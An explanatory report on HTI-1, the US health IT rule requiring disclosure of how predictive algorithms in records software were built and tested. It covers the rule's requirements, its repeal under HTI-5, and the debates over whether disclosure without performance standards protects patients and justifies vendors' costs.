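# Critiques and assessments of HTI-1, the US rule on algorithm transparency in health records software

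## What did HTI-1 require, and what has happened to it?

HTI-1 (short for "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability") is a US federal regulation that required developers of health records software to disclose how the predictive algorithms in their products were built, tested and maintained. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, published the rule in January 2024, and developers had to comply with its algorithm provisions from the start of 2025. In October 2026 ONC finalized a later rule, HTI-5, which removes those provisions on 28 December 2026.

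HTI-1 also covers data standards, reporting to public health agencies and the exchange of records between providers, but the algorithm provisions drew the most attention from people who study medical AI.

### The certification program

ONC coordinates federal work on electronic health records, mainly through a certification program. It publishes criteria, each describing something that records software must be able to do, such as store a family health history or send a patient's summary to another provider. Certification bodies that ONC authorizes then certify the products that meet the criteria.

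The certification program is voluntary, so a company may sell records software without a certificate, but few hospitals buy uncertified software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software. This is largely because of Medicare, the federal health insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains, so a vendor that gave up certification would have few hospitals left to sell to.

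ONC made the algorithm provisions hard for vendors to avoid by tying them to the program's "Base EHR" (electronic health record) definition, a core set of capabilities that includes patient demographics, physicians' orders and decision support. HTI-1 replaced an older criterion on clinical decision support with a new one called "decision support interventions" (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)). Through 31 December 2024, a product could satisfy the Base EHR definition with either criterion. From 1 January 2025, only the new one counted, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023).

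According to ONC's developer guide, *Decision support interventions* (2024), a company attests to its certification body that its product complies, and no laboratory test is required. The certification body verifies that the company has made the attestation.

### Which tools count as predictive

In HTI-1, an "intervention" is a software feature, such as an alert, reminder, order set or dashboard, rather than a medical treatment. The rule divides these decision support interventions (DSIs) into two classes and requires far more of the predictive class.

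A predictive DSI is technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data". Its output can be a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. For example, an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a predictive DSI if its model learned from past patients' records which combinations of vital signs and laboratory results tend to precede sepsis.

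An evidence-based DSI applies rules that people wrote in advance. Mintz gives the example of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores the condition of a patient's organs by criteria that experts agreed on. Another example is a reminder, based on a national guideline, to book a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks. The class covers only tools that the software actively presents to clinicians as they work and that relate to a patient's care. The rule requires 13 items of information about each tool: a citation for the underlying research or guideline, the developer, the funder, the release and revision dates, and whether the tool uses each of nine kinds of patient data, including race, sex, date of birth and social circumstances.

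A tool counts as predictive if it learned from data, even by a simple method. ONC includes some long-established risk formulas from the medical literature, such as one for cardiovascular disease and the LACE+ index, which uses length of stay, emergency visits and other facts about a patient. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, large language models would likely qualify too, if a certified developer supplies them and clinicians use them to support decisions. ONC did not exempt tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates as medical devices. ONC published examples but does not rule on individual products, so developers classify their own tools.

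A second condition limits the developer's duties to the predictive tools that it "supplies" as part of its certified product. These include tools built by the developer or its subsidiary, and another company's tool if the developer includes it in the product, for instance under a contract covering its use. If a hospital builds its own sepsis model, or buys one separately, and runs it inside the records software, the records vendor must provide fields where the hospital can enter information about the model, but does not have to fill them in. A developer can also earn certification without supplying any predictive tools.

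### The 31 source attributes

For each predictive DSI it supplies, the developer must give users complete, current, plain-language descriptions of 31 items, which the rule calls source attributes. ONC later called the requirement a "model card", machine learning researchers' term for a short structured document describing a model.

The regulation sorts the 31 items into nine groups. The last column of the table shows the kind of statement each group calls for, using invented entries for an imaginary sepsis alert.

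| Group | Items | What the developer describes | Possible entry for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | The developer and its contact details, the funder, the value that the tool produces, and the type of output | The vendor built and paid for the alert; the output is a prediction, a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis within six hours |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Nurses and doctors on adult wards use the score to decide whom to examine first; it informs their judgement and does not replace it |
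| Cautions | 2 | Tasks, settings or populations to avoid; known risks and limitations | Unsuitable for children; false alarms are common after surgery |
| Development data | 4 | Who was in the training data and who was not, which demographic and social variables the model uses, how representative the data are, and how relevant they are to the intended setting | Training data came from adults at three city teaching hospitals; age and sex are inputs; rural patients are scarce |
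| Fairness process | 2 | The approach to making the output fair, and the approach to managing or reducing bias | The team compared missed cases across racial groups and adjusted the model |
| External validation | 4 | Where the tool's validity and fairness were assessed outside its original data, by whom, on which patients and how | A university team ran the alert on one year of admissions at a fourth hospital |
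| Performance | 5 | Measures of validity and of fairness, in data from the original source and in outside data; references to studies of patient outcomes | The share of sepsis cases that the alert caught in each data set, overall and by patient group; a link to a study of deaths |
| Maintenance | 4 | How, and how often, someone monitors validity and fairness; results for both in local data | Checks every three months; results from the hospital's own patients |
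| Updates | 2 | How the developer updates the tool, and how often it corrects performance once it finds a problem | Retraining once a year; corrections every quarter |

Developers do not have to possess all of this information. For 11 of the 31 items, the regulation requires the software to indicate when nothing is available to review. These are the four on external validation, the three on outside performance and patient outcomes, the two on results in local data, and the two on updates. Guidance that ONC added in September 2024 covers every listed attribute. If a developer lacks information for one, as may happen with a tool that is many years old, the software should show "Unknown". ONC expects the developer to look diligently for the information first, and to supply it if it later becomes available.

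ONC prescribes no format for presenting the attributes and suggests that developers agree on one with their customers. The software only has to show the attributes to a "limited set of identified users" whom the hospital chooses, such as administrators and a few clinicians. These users must also be able to edit the attributes and add new ones, so a hospital could record its own test results beside the vendor's. The developer is not responsible for the accuracy of what these users enter. Mintz also points out that the rule does not require anyone to read the information.

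### Risk management, a public summary and upkeep

HTI-1 adds a duty of conduct to the duty of disclosure. For each predictive DSI that it supplies, a developer must carry out three kinds of risk management:

- **Risk analysis** examines possible harms connected with eight characteristics: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy.
- **Risk mitigation** means taking steps to reduce the risks that the analysis identifies.
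- **Governance** means having policies and working controls for the tool, including for how the developer acquires, manages and uses data.

A developer analyzing the sepsis alert might find that the score becomes unreliable when laboratory results arrive late. The developer might then have the software withhold the score until the results are in, and assign a team to approve later changes. Developers can choose their own method. ONC encourages using a framework, and mentions the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, but does not require one.

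Anyone can read a summary of these risk practices, which the developer must submit to its certification body for review before it can obtain a certificate. The summary need not disclose code, how the developer tuned the model, or how it selected the input variables, all of which vendors had wanted to protect as intellectual property. By contrast, the 31 source attributes need only be available to selected users inside the hospital.

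Since 1 January 2025, developers have had to keep reviewing the source attributes, the risk management practices and the public summary, and to update them as necessary.

### Who judges whether a tool is good enough

ONC wanted the disclosures to help users decide whether a predictive tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, five qualities that it abbreviates to FAVES. Mintz reproduces working definitions from a letter of voluntary commitments that 28 health care providers and insurers signed:

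- **Fair:** the model's outcomes show no prejudice or favoritism toward a person or group because of inherent or acquired characteristics.
- **Appropriate:** the outputs suit the particular setting and population.
- **Valid:** the model estimates what it should estimate, accurately, in both internal and external data.
- **Effective:** the model has shown a benefit in real-world conditions.
- **Safe:** the model carries no known unacceptable risk, and its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks.

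ONC set no threshold for any of the five. It also did not specify which statistics developers must use to measure validity or fairness, so the makers of two sepsis alerts can report different measures and both comply. The rule requires a developer whose alert misses half of all sepsis cases to describe that performance, but the hospital judges whether it is good enough.

### From proposal to repeal

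ONC proposed HTI-1 in April 2023, according to *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, a departmental announcement reprinted by Health IT Answers. The announcement called the transparency requirements the first of their kind. ONC published the final text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 9 January 2024. The rule as a whole took effect on 8 February, but developers had until the end of the year to certify their products to the new decision support criterion.

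The algorithm provisions had been binding for just under a year when the department announced a plan to remove them. Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025) reported the announcement on 22 December 2025. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register a week later, and ONC took comments until 27 February 2026. By Reed Smith's count, the broad deregulatory package would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revised seven more. In *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, Drummond Group judged the change to the decision support criterion the most consequential of the seven revisions.

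ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026, having scaled the package back considerably. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) counts 14 criteria removed and seven still marked for revision. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that hospitals will also lose the model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

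HTI-5 removes two requirements from section 170.315(b)(11):

- **The source attributes.** Paragraph (iv) lists them, and paragraph (v) governs how users read and edit them.
- **Risk management for predictive tools.** This is paragraph (vi).

ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the criterion that contains them for revision rather than outright removal. The criterion's first three paragraphs concern other functions, such as when an intervention appears on the screen and who can configure or activate it.

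HTI-5 has two effective dates. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews major rules for Congress, gives 28 December 2026 as the effective date for all but three of the rule's amending instructions. Those three take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Nonalgorithmic, the repeal of the algorithm provisions takes effect on the earlier date. That fits the proposal's chart, in which ONC tied the decision support changes to the final rule's effective date and reserved January 2027 for other criteria, such as family health history.

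In early December 2026, the source attribute and risk management requirements are still in the regulation. After 28 December, developers will no longer have to meet them for certification, though they may still publish the same information and hospitals may demand it in a contract.

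## Can disclosure protect patients when no performance standard is set?

HTI-1 did not bar any tool from use, however badly it performed. Disclosure protects patients only if several steps succeed. The developer has to describe the tool fully and truthfully. Someone at the hospital has to read the description and judge whether the tool suits the hospital's patients, ideally by testing it on them. The hospital then has to act on that judgment by rejecting the tool, changing how staff use it or pressing the vendor to fix it. If any step fails, a poor sepsis alert, for example, stays in use. The available evidence points to weaknesses at every step, though it also shows that hospitals struggle to judge tools without this kind of information.

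### Why ONC chose disclosure

In the preamble to the final rule, ONC explained that it considered consistent information necessary for judging the quality of predictive tools. It did not aim to approve the tools or guarantee their quality.

ONC thought it "premature" to require specific measures or minimum scores, mainly because there was no consensus on how to evaluate tools against the FAVES qualities. Industry groups and academics were developing methods, but few organizations applied them consistently. ONC also wanted to avoid holding back young technologies with large potential benefits. It declined some commenters' requests to focus on high-risk tools, partly because ranking tools by risk is complex and partly because researchers had documented harm from apparently minor ones, such as appointment scheduling software.

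Most commenters supported the proposal, though a minority thought ONC was acting too early or beyond its legal authority. Several others argued that the proposal was too weak because it did not hold developers accountable or ensure that anyone had validated a tool for all the patients it would affect. ONC replied that users would be able to see whether a model had been adequately validated and tested for fairness. That only partly answers the objection, because a developer can comply by reporting that no outside validation exists.

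### Are the disclosures complete and true?

The most detailed evidence on how completely developers document their models predates the rule. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Lu, Callahan and colleagues merged 15 published guidelines on what developers should report about a medical model into a list of 220 distinct items. They then looked for those items in documents from Epic Systems, a major vendor of records software, covering 12 of its most widely adopted models as of March 2021. Four reviewers read each document and a fifth settled disagreements. The median document reported 39% of the items that applied to it, with a range of 31% to 47%.

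The 39% figure makes Epic's documents look worse than they were. Nobody expects a developer to satisfy 15 guidelines at once, and 77 of the 220 items came from one guideline. Of the 12 items most common across the guidelines, nine appeared in every document, including what the model predicts and how clinicians should use it. The more worrying gaps concerned reliability and fairness. The table compares some of these gaps with HTI-1's later requirements.

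| Information | Share of Epic documents reporting it | Treatment under HTI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| External validation: method and data | 33% | Listed, but the developer may indicate that none is available |
| Performance by patient subgroup | 33% | Measures of fairness listed; the developer chooses which |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases caught) | 42% | Measures of validity listed; the developer chooses which |
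| Specificity (share of unaffected patients correctly left unflagged) | 8% | As for sensitivity |
| Confidence intervals or other measures of uncertainty | 0% | Not listed |
| Amount of missing data | 8% | Not listed |
| How the developer updates the model | 42% | Listed, but the developer may indicate that nothing is available |
| Funding | 0% | Listed |

HTI-1 would have filled some of these gaps, but developers may mark 11 items as unavailable, including those that matter most for judging reliability, such as external validation. If that item is marked unavailable, a hospital at least learns that the vendor has no outside test to offer, but this doesn't help it work out how well the alert performs.

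After Lu and colleagues released an early version of their paper and talked to Epic's data scientists, Epic added confidence intervals, its method for handling missing data and more detail about its algorithms to its documentation. This is good evidence that outside scrutiny can improve disclosure, but it doesn't show that the models improved. HTI-1 did little to encourage such scrutiny, because developers have to show the source attributes only to selected users inside a hospital. Lu and colleagues withheld the passages behind their ratings out of respect for Epic's copyright. Their study also covers only one vendor, and the reviewers agreed on 76% of their ratings, so some of the percentages depend on judgement.

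Checking that a disclosure is true is harder than checking that it is complete. Certification relies on the developer's own attestation, so nobody has to rerun the sepsis alert to check its reported sensitivity. Developers must also submit plans and results for what ONC calls real world testing, but the tests here are meant to demonstrate each type of decision support in use, and developers have wide latitude in designing them. ONC also proposed requiring developers to document their risk management in detail, but dropped that requirement from the final rule.

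A Texas case shows why unverified claims are a concern. In September 2024 the state's attorney general settled with a health AI developer that, according to the California Department of Justice (2026), had made false claims about its products to health care providers. A settlement is not a court finding, and the case did not arise from an HTI-1 disclosure. The Texas attorney general acted under powers separate from ONC's certification program. California raised the case in a letter opposing the repeal of HTI-1's disclosure requirements. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, acknowledged that inadequate or misleading model cards would do little to help providers, but argued that ONC should improve the cards instead of abolishing them.

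### Does a result from one hospital hold at another?

Even an accurate disclosure can mislead a hospital whose patients differ from those in the vendor's data. Critics most often cite Epic's sepsis alert, which had the highest adoption score in Epic's documents when Lu and colleagues reviewed them in March 2021. Later that year, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the alert in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model after criticism of its faulty alarms. The California Department of Justice cites both the study and the STAT report in its discussion of flawed algorithms.

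Angus, Khera and colleagues write in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (2025) that a sepsis alert spread without prior peer-reviewed evaluation, and that its high rates of missed cases and false alarms led to calls for mandatory evaluation before broad use. The paper reports on a meeting of clinicians, researchers and developers that the medical journal *JAMA* convened.

Lu and colleagues rated the documentation for Epic's alert as covering 71% of the applicable items in one guideline designed for clinicians, but 15% of those in a guideline that deals largely with deployment and monitoring. A hospital could therefore have read a fairly full description of the model and still known little about how to detect a failure on its own wards.

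Simple arithmetic explains part of the problem. Take an invented alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The vendor measures it at Hospital A, where 7% of patients have sepsis, and sells it to Hospital B, where 2% do. The share of alerts that are right is:

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Here prevalence means the share of patients who have the condition. For every 1,000 patients, the two hospitals would see the following:

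| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| Cases the alert catches | 56 | 16 |
| Cases it misses | 14 | 4 |
| False alarms | 93 | 98 |
| Total alerts | 149 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 38% | 14% |

The vendor could truthfully report that 38% of alerts are correct, even though six in seven alerts at Hospital B would be false. Nurses there might reasonably start to ignore the alerts.

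Hospital B could predict this before buying the alert if it knew the sensitivity, the specificity and its own sepsis rate. Only one of the 12 Epic documents gave a specificity. All 12 gave the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but a hospital cannot tell from it alone how many alerts will be false. Because HTI-1 lets developers choose which statistics to report, a vendor could comply without disclosing the numbers Hospital B needs.

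The example also optimistically assumes that the alert's sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new hospital. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes substantial drops in the performance of radiology systems at hospitals whose patients and data differed from those in training. Angus and colleagues add that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, how well staff are trained and where they use it. A description of the model alone cannot capture all of these factors.

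Some failures do not appear in performance figures. A 2019 study in *Science*, which the California Department of Justice recounts, examined an algorithm that used health care costs as a proxy for medical need when selecting patients for intensive support. Black patients tended to have less access to care, and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Lu and colleagues warn that comparing performance across subgroups would not expose this kind of bias, because the outcome measure is biased.

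Disclosure may work better than a performance standard in such a case. A model that predicts costs well could pass a minimum accuracy test, but HTI-1 requires the developer to describe the value the tool produces. A careful reader who saw "expected cost" in that description might ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

### Can hospitals judge and test the tools?

Testing a tool on a hospital's own patients is the obvious way to check whether it works outside the setting where it was developed, but HTI-1 does not require this local validation. The rule relies on hospitals to examine their tools, and the evidence on how hospitals behave is not reassuring.

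In August 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many reported relying on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, according to a letter from the California Department of Justice. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and said that vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking internally whether this affected bias. The letter does not give the number of hospitals behind each finding, so it is unclear how common these practices are.

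These findings partly support HTI-1, which aimed to reveal the information that hospitals said they could not see. They also suggest that the rule's effect could be limited, because a hospital that accepts a vendor's word that a tool is unbiased may accept the vendor's model card just as readily.

Cost makes testing less likely. Angus and colleagues observe that a hospital may see little expense in switching on a tool already in its records software, whereas training, maintenance and monitoring can be expensive. Insurers do not pay for the use of most AI tools, and when they do, the payment does not cover the full cost. A hospital with a small budget can therefore afford to run the sepsis alert much more easily than to test it.

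Hospitals also differ in their ability to do this work. Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of AI governance, along with federal rules and guidance, and named unequal governance capacity as one of four critical gaps in US oversight. The studies varied widely in design, so the review is better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is.

Professional guidance has begun to go further than HTI-1. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, recommend that hospitals validate models on their own patients and workflows before deployment and monitor them continuously afterward. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that it is still unclear who in the US is responsible for validating models and who pays when something goes wrong.

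Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, a federal civil rights provision, gives hospitals a firmer reason to look at the disclosures. It requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or certain other characteristics as inputs. The source attributes supply much of that information, and the California Department of Justice argues that compliance will be harder without them. But identifying a tool's inputs is a much smaller task than testing its accuracy. It also still depends on someone opening the disclosure, and ONC came to doubt that users were doing so.

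### What critics would require instead

Raj Ratwani, David Classen and Christopher Longhurst, a physician and the chief clinical and innovation officer at UC San Diego Health, have argued that developers and hospitals should share responsibility for oversight. Longhurst's slide presentation *Supporting Health AI for Impact* includes the main elements of their proposal: more outcome data from companies, independent testing and certification of algorithms, and mandatory local testing by hospitals.

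Longhurst wants the FDA to have more authority to demand transparent outcome data and to monitor products after sale. The presentation also quotes a 2024 proposal in *JAMA* that companies should have to show clinically important differences in patient outcomes before selling a tool. The argument is that an accurate model may have little effect on care. In an emergency department trial of software that analyzed chest X-rays, users agreed in 86% of survey responses that it was easy to use, but reported an effect on clinical decisions in only 20%. By contrast, a hospital's deployment of COMPOSER, a sepsis model, was associated with a 17% relative fall in in-hospital sepsis deaths.

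Studies that measure clinical outcomes are scarce. One literature search in Longhurst's slides covered more than 9,000 articles and found four. These studies are also difficult to run, and requiring one before sale could delay useful tools or favor companies that can afford the research. A good result also wouldn't guarantee the same benefit for every buyer. If COMPOSER reduced deaths partly because nurses responded quickly, a hospital with fewer nurses might see a smaller benefit.

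Longhurst proposes that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, require hospitals to test and monitor their AI tools locally. This would directly check whether a tool that works at one hospital also works at another, and CMS can influence nearly every hospital through its payment rules. But the work would be hardest for hospitals with the fewest analysts, and some might switch off a useful alert to avoid it.

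Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure an alert's performance precisely, a problem that money does not easily solve. Suppose Hospital B in the earlier example tests the alert on 1,000 patients, of whom only 20 have sepsis, and the alert catches 16 of those cases. The measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the alert is mediocre or excellent. Checking performance separately for each racial group would leave only a handful of cases in each.

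An assurance laboratory would test models independently, using data from several hospitals, and share the results or certify the models that pass. Pooling data would help with small sample sizes, and one laboratory test could save many hospitals from repeating the same work. In slides, Longhurst stresses that public health systems with diverse patients need to be well represented in validation. Otherwise, a certificate might be of little use to the hospitals that most need outside help.

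A laboratory still tests a tool outside the hospital that will use it, and cannot easily reproduce how a particular ward responds to an alarm. Someone also has to pay for the tests. Angus and colleagues argue that certification and monitoring will not be enough without new evaluation methods and a nationally representative data infrastructure. They also note that most standards for responsible AI focus on safety monitoring or compliance with set processes, and do not address whether a tool improves outcomes.

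Combining laboratory certification with local testing, as Longhurst proposes, would address some of these weaknesses. A laboratory could estimate sensitivity from thousands of cases, and a small hospital could then focus on simpler checks, such as how many alerts are false and whether staff respond. Doing both would cost more than doing either alone, and ONC could not have required it through HTI-1, because its authority covers the developers of certified software, not the hospitals that use it.

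Under any of these proposals, it is still hard to decide how good is good enough. If regulators required at least 30% of sepsis alerts to be right, the invented alert would pass at Hospital A and fail at Hospital B, even though the software is identical. A minimum sensitivity would avoid that result but would not limit false alarms. The right balance between missed cases and false alarms also depends on what follows an alert. A hospital can tolerate many more false alarms if a nurse spends a minute checking the patient than if a doctor starts antibiotics. Even the EU AI Act, which sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, requires only an "appropriate" level and gives no number.

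Regulators could standardize the measures without setting a pass mark. They could require developers to report each sepsis alert's sensitivity and specificity at a stated alert threshold, with confidence intervals and the share of test patients who had sepsis. Hospitals could then compare products and estimate their own false alarms. ONC considered it too early for mandatory measures in 2024, but mandating them does not require agreement on a single standard for all hospitals. Lu and colleagues had already called for a shorter set of items that developers can feasibly report and that hospitals need when deciding whether to deploy a model.

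## Did anyone use the disclosures enough to justify their cost to vendors?

ONC proposed the repeal, arguing that there was no public evidence that the source attributes were used or had any benefit, and that the requirement burdened vendors and held back innovation. California's attorney general replied that hospitals wanted the information. Neither cited a count of how often hospital staff opened the source attributes.

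### ONC's case for removal

In the HTI-5 proposal, ONC cited developers' reports that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. This is easy to believe, because a nurse who receives a sepsis alert needs to check the patient and has little use at that moment for a description of the training data.

ONC also said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute since the start of 2025, or that the disclosures had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients.

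In HTI-1, ONC expected hospitals to use the disclosures to choose more accurate tools, and estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By December 2025, it had found no published research showing that the disclosures had improved hospitals' choices, and it concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find them valuable.

Presidential policy also influenced the repeal. A January 2025 executive order directed agencies to review actions taken under President Biden's order on AI and undo those that conflicted with the new administration's aim of American dominance in AI. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the disclosures more than six months before Biden's order, but noted that the two had similar aims. The California Department of Justice replied that an executive order alone cannot justify the repeal. It cited rulings that an agency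 carrying out a president's directive must still pass "arbitrary-and-capricious" review, in which a court considers whether the agency has given adequate reasons.

### What the missing evidence can show

ONC said it had no evidence that anyone used the disclosures, but it cites no hospital survey, software logs or other study that looked for use. Its statement would suggest that the disclosures went unused only if someone had looked for use and found little.

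ONC supports its claim about clinicians by citing an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, a trade group for records software companies. These companies can see how customers use their products, so they may well be right. But they wanted relief from the requirements, and they wrote only 15 weeks after the duty began. ONC reports no usage figures from them.

ONC did have usage figures for another certification criterion that the same proposal would have removed, which covered reconciling a patient's records from different providers. ONC argued that this feature was already in wide use, citing vendors' real world testing results for 2024, in which Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications. For the source attributes, the first full year of results would have been 2025, and ONC announced the repeal before that year ended. It could have asked vendors to count how often users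 opened the attributes, then waited for the results.

Even a low count would have been hard to interpret so early, because a hospital that adopted a sepsis alert in 2022 might not look at the disclosure until it next reviewed the alert or renewed the contract. Less than a year leaves little time for new purchasing decisions, let alone published research on their effects.

The most likely explanation for the lack of examples is that the disclosures had little visible effect in their first year. If they had quickly changed many decisions, some hospitals would probably have said so when ONC proposed to remove them. California had a strong reason to cite a hospital that had rejected or changed a tool after reading its source attributes, but its letter names none. It is unknown whether the disclosures would have had more effect by their fifth year.

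### Who was supposed to read them?

Nonalgorithmic, a physician's website, accepts that few clinicians read the disclosures at the bedside, but argues that they mattered more to the hospital teams responsible for AI governance, purchasing and safety. An AI committee could ask for the disclosures before switching a tool on, and later compare the tool's results with the vendor's claims.

HTI-1's design fits this account, since the software had to show the attributes only to a limited set of users the hospital chose. The account also implies that the number of people who open a disclosure is a poor measure of its value. For example, one analyst might read the description of a sepsis alert, notice that the vendor never tested it on patients like the hospital's own, and persuade the committee to delay it, which would affect every patient on the wards.

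This weakens ONC's point about busy clinicians but doesn't refute its whole case. ONC's claim about missing evidence also covered administrators, and the assumption it abandoned was partly about how hospitals choose tools. Defenders of the disclosures still need to show that governance teams used them.

California's evidence mainly shows that hospitals wanted the information. The state's inquiry into hospitals' decision tools began more than two years before the disclosure duty took effect. Health care providers told the attorney general's office that they needed understandable and comprehensive information from vendors, but hospitals that want this information may still not read it when they receive it.

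The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI, which publishes its own model card. In March 2025 the Coalition collected more than 150 responses from members, and about 90% rated AI transparency as important. Support was especially high for disclosing a model's limitations and risks, and for testing it for bias in real-world use. But members of a coalition on responsible AI are likely to favor transparency, and the respondents included technology companies and academics as well as health systems.

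The Coalition's experience with its own model card is more informative. According to California, the Coalition deployed the card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. This suggests that some large buyers will put effort into using a model card. The letter does not report how many staff read the cards or whether any hospital changed a decision because of them.

Some buyers want more detail than a model card provides. The vendor disclosure framework from the Health AI Partnership (HAIP), a collaboration that helps health systems adopt AI, describes a card written for clinicians as not detailed enough for purchasing decisions. If this is right, ONC may have seen little use of the disclosures partly because they tried to serve two audiences, with too much detail for a nurse and too little for a purchasing team.

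### California's other replies

Attorney General Bonta also objected that ONC had only restated its lack of evidence of benefits. He argued that providers' support for transparency was a reason to continue the policy. This is one of his weaker arguments, because support for a policy doesn't show that it improves care.

ONC had also objected that HTI-1 did not cover many competing AI companies. Bonta answered that ONC should not set its standards by the "lowest common denominator".

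Bonta argued that model cards help innovation because they make it easier to share validation and test results, and because hospitals more readily adopt tools they trust. ONC argued the opposite, citing developers who told it the requirements were burdensome and harmed innovation. Both effects are plausible, but neither side gives much evidence. In its argument for removal, ONC names no product that a company delayed or abandoned because of HTI-1, and Bonta doesn't name any that succeeded because of its model card.

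Bonta did not claim that disclosure was sufficient. In his letter, he recalled the limits his office had pointed out in its 2023 comments on HTI-1, including the difficulty of achieving transparency in an industry with so many companies.

### How commenters divided

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the disclosures, but gives no figures. The regulation-tracking website congress.wiki counted 305 comments on the HTI-5 proposal as a whole. That total doesn't show how many comments addressed the disclosures, because the proposal also covered dozens of other certification criteria and the rules on sharing patient data.

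Several organizations did object to this part of the proposal or express concern about it:

- AAJ (2026), the American Association for Justice, called the requirements "key to safeguarding patients" from errors involving AI. It represents trial lawyers, who would also find a vendor's written claims useful when suing over an injury.
- WEDI, an industry group that works on the exchange of health data, opposed revising the decision support requirements, according to TechTarget.
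- ACP (2026), the American College of Physicians, considered the proposed changes as a whole "overly aggressive". It listed AI transparency standards among the rules that directly affect how physicians make clinical decisions.

NRHA, the National Rural Health Association, told ONC that it had supported HTI-1 partly because the rule improved algorithm transparency.

By contrast, the vendors' trade group, the EHR Association, suggested ways to deregulate the certification program in an April 2025 letter that ONC cites repeatedly. When ONC released the final rule, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. Its short statement did not mention model cards.

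These positions are consistent with Nonalgorithmic's claim, but a handful of letters cannot confirm a large majority. The companies that had to produce the disclosures favored removal, while several groups that speak for users or patients resisted it.

### What the disclosures cost vendors

Developers worried about the amount of work and the short deadlines, according to *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*, a Healthcare IT News article about a later ONC rule. ONC published HTI-1 less than 12 months before developers had to comply. Some developers also worried about their trade secrets, which HTI-1 partly protected.

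ONC had already made one concession in HTI-1, by dropping a proposal that software should flag missing source attributes for other companies' tools.

HTI-1 also required certified software to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard federal list of patient data. Developers told ONC that this was costly and of questionable value, because the list includes items a predictive model is unlikely to need, such as the type of phone number. In HTI-5, ONC proposed to shorten the list, which it could have done while keeping the disclosures.

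In HTI-1, ONC estimated that implementing the whole decision support criterion would take 2,200 to 4,600 hours, which HTI-5 treats as the time needed per product. At HTI-5's rate of $139 an hour, which includes benefits and overhead, that is roughly $306,000 to $639,000 per product. Vendors with certified products have already spent most of this money and cannot recover it through the repeal.

The repeal saves the continuing costs. ONC estimated these costs for the 232 products it counted as certified to the criterion, which came from 183 developers. The table breaks down the estimate using the proposal's hours and hourly rate.

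| Work that vendors would avoid | Hours per product each year | Annual savings for all 232 products |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the software features | 211 to 442 | $6.8 million to $14.3 million |
| Updating source attributes | 0 to 1,085 | $0 to $35.0 million |
| Managing risks and updating the related information | 0 to 285 | $0 to $9.2 million |
| **Total** | **211 to 1,812** | **$6.8 million to $58.4 million** |

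The range is wide because the work depends on how many predictive tools a developer supplies. The upper figure applies only if all 232 products need the maximum number of hours. Some developers supply few tools or none, and a company that offers the same sepsis alert in two products could reuse much of the description. If ONC's estimate of the hours is right, the true total is probably well below $58.4 million.

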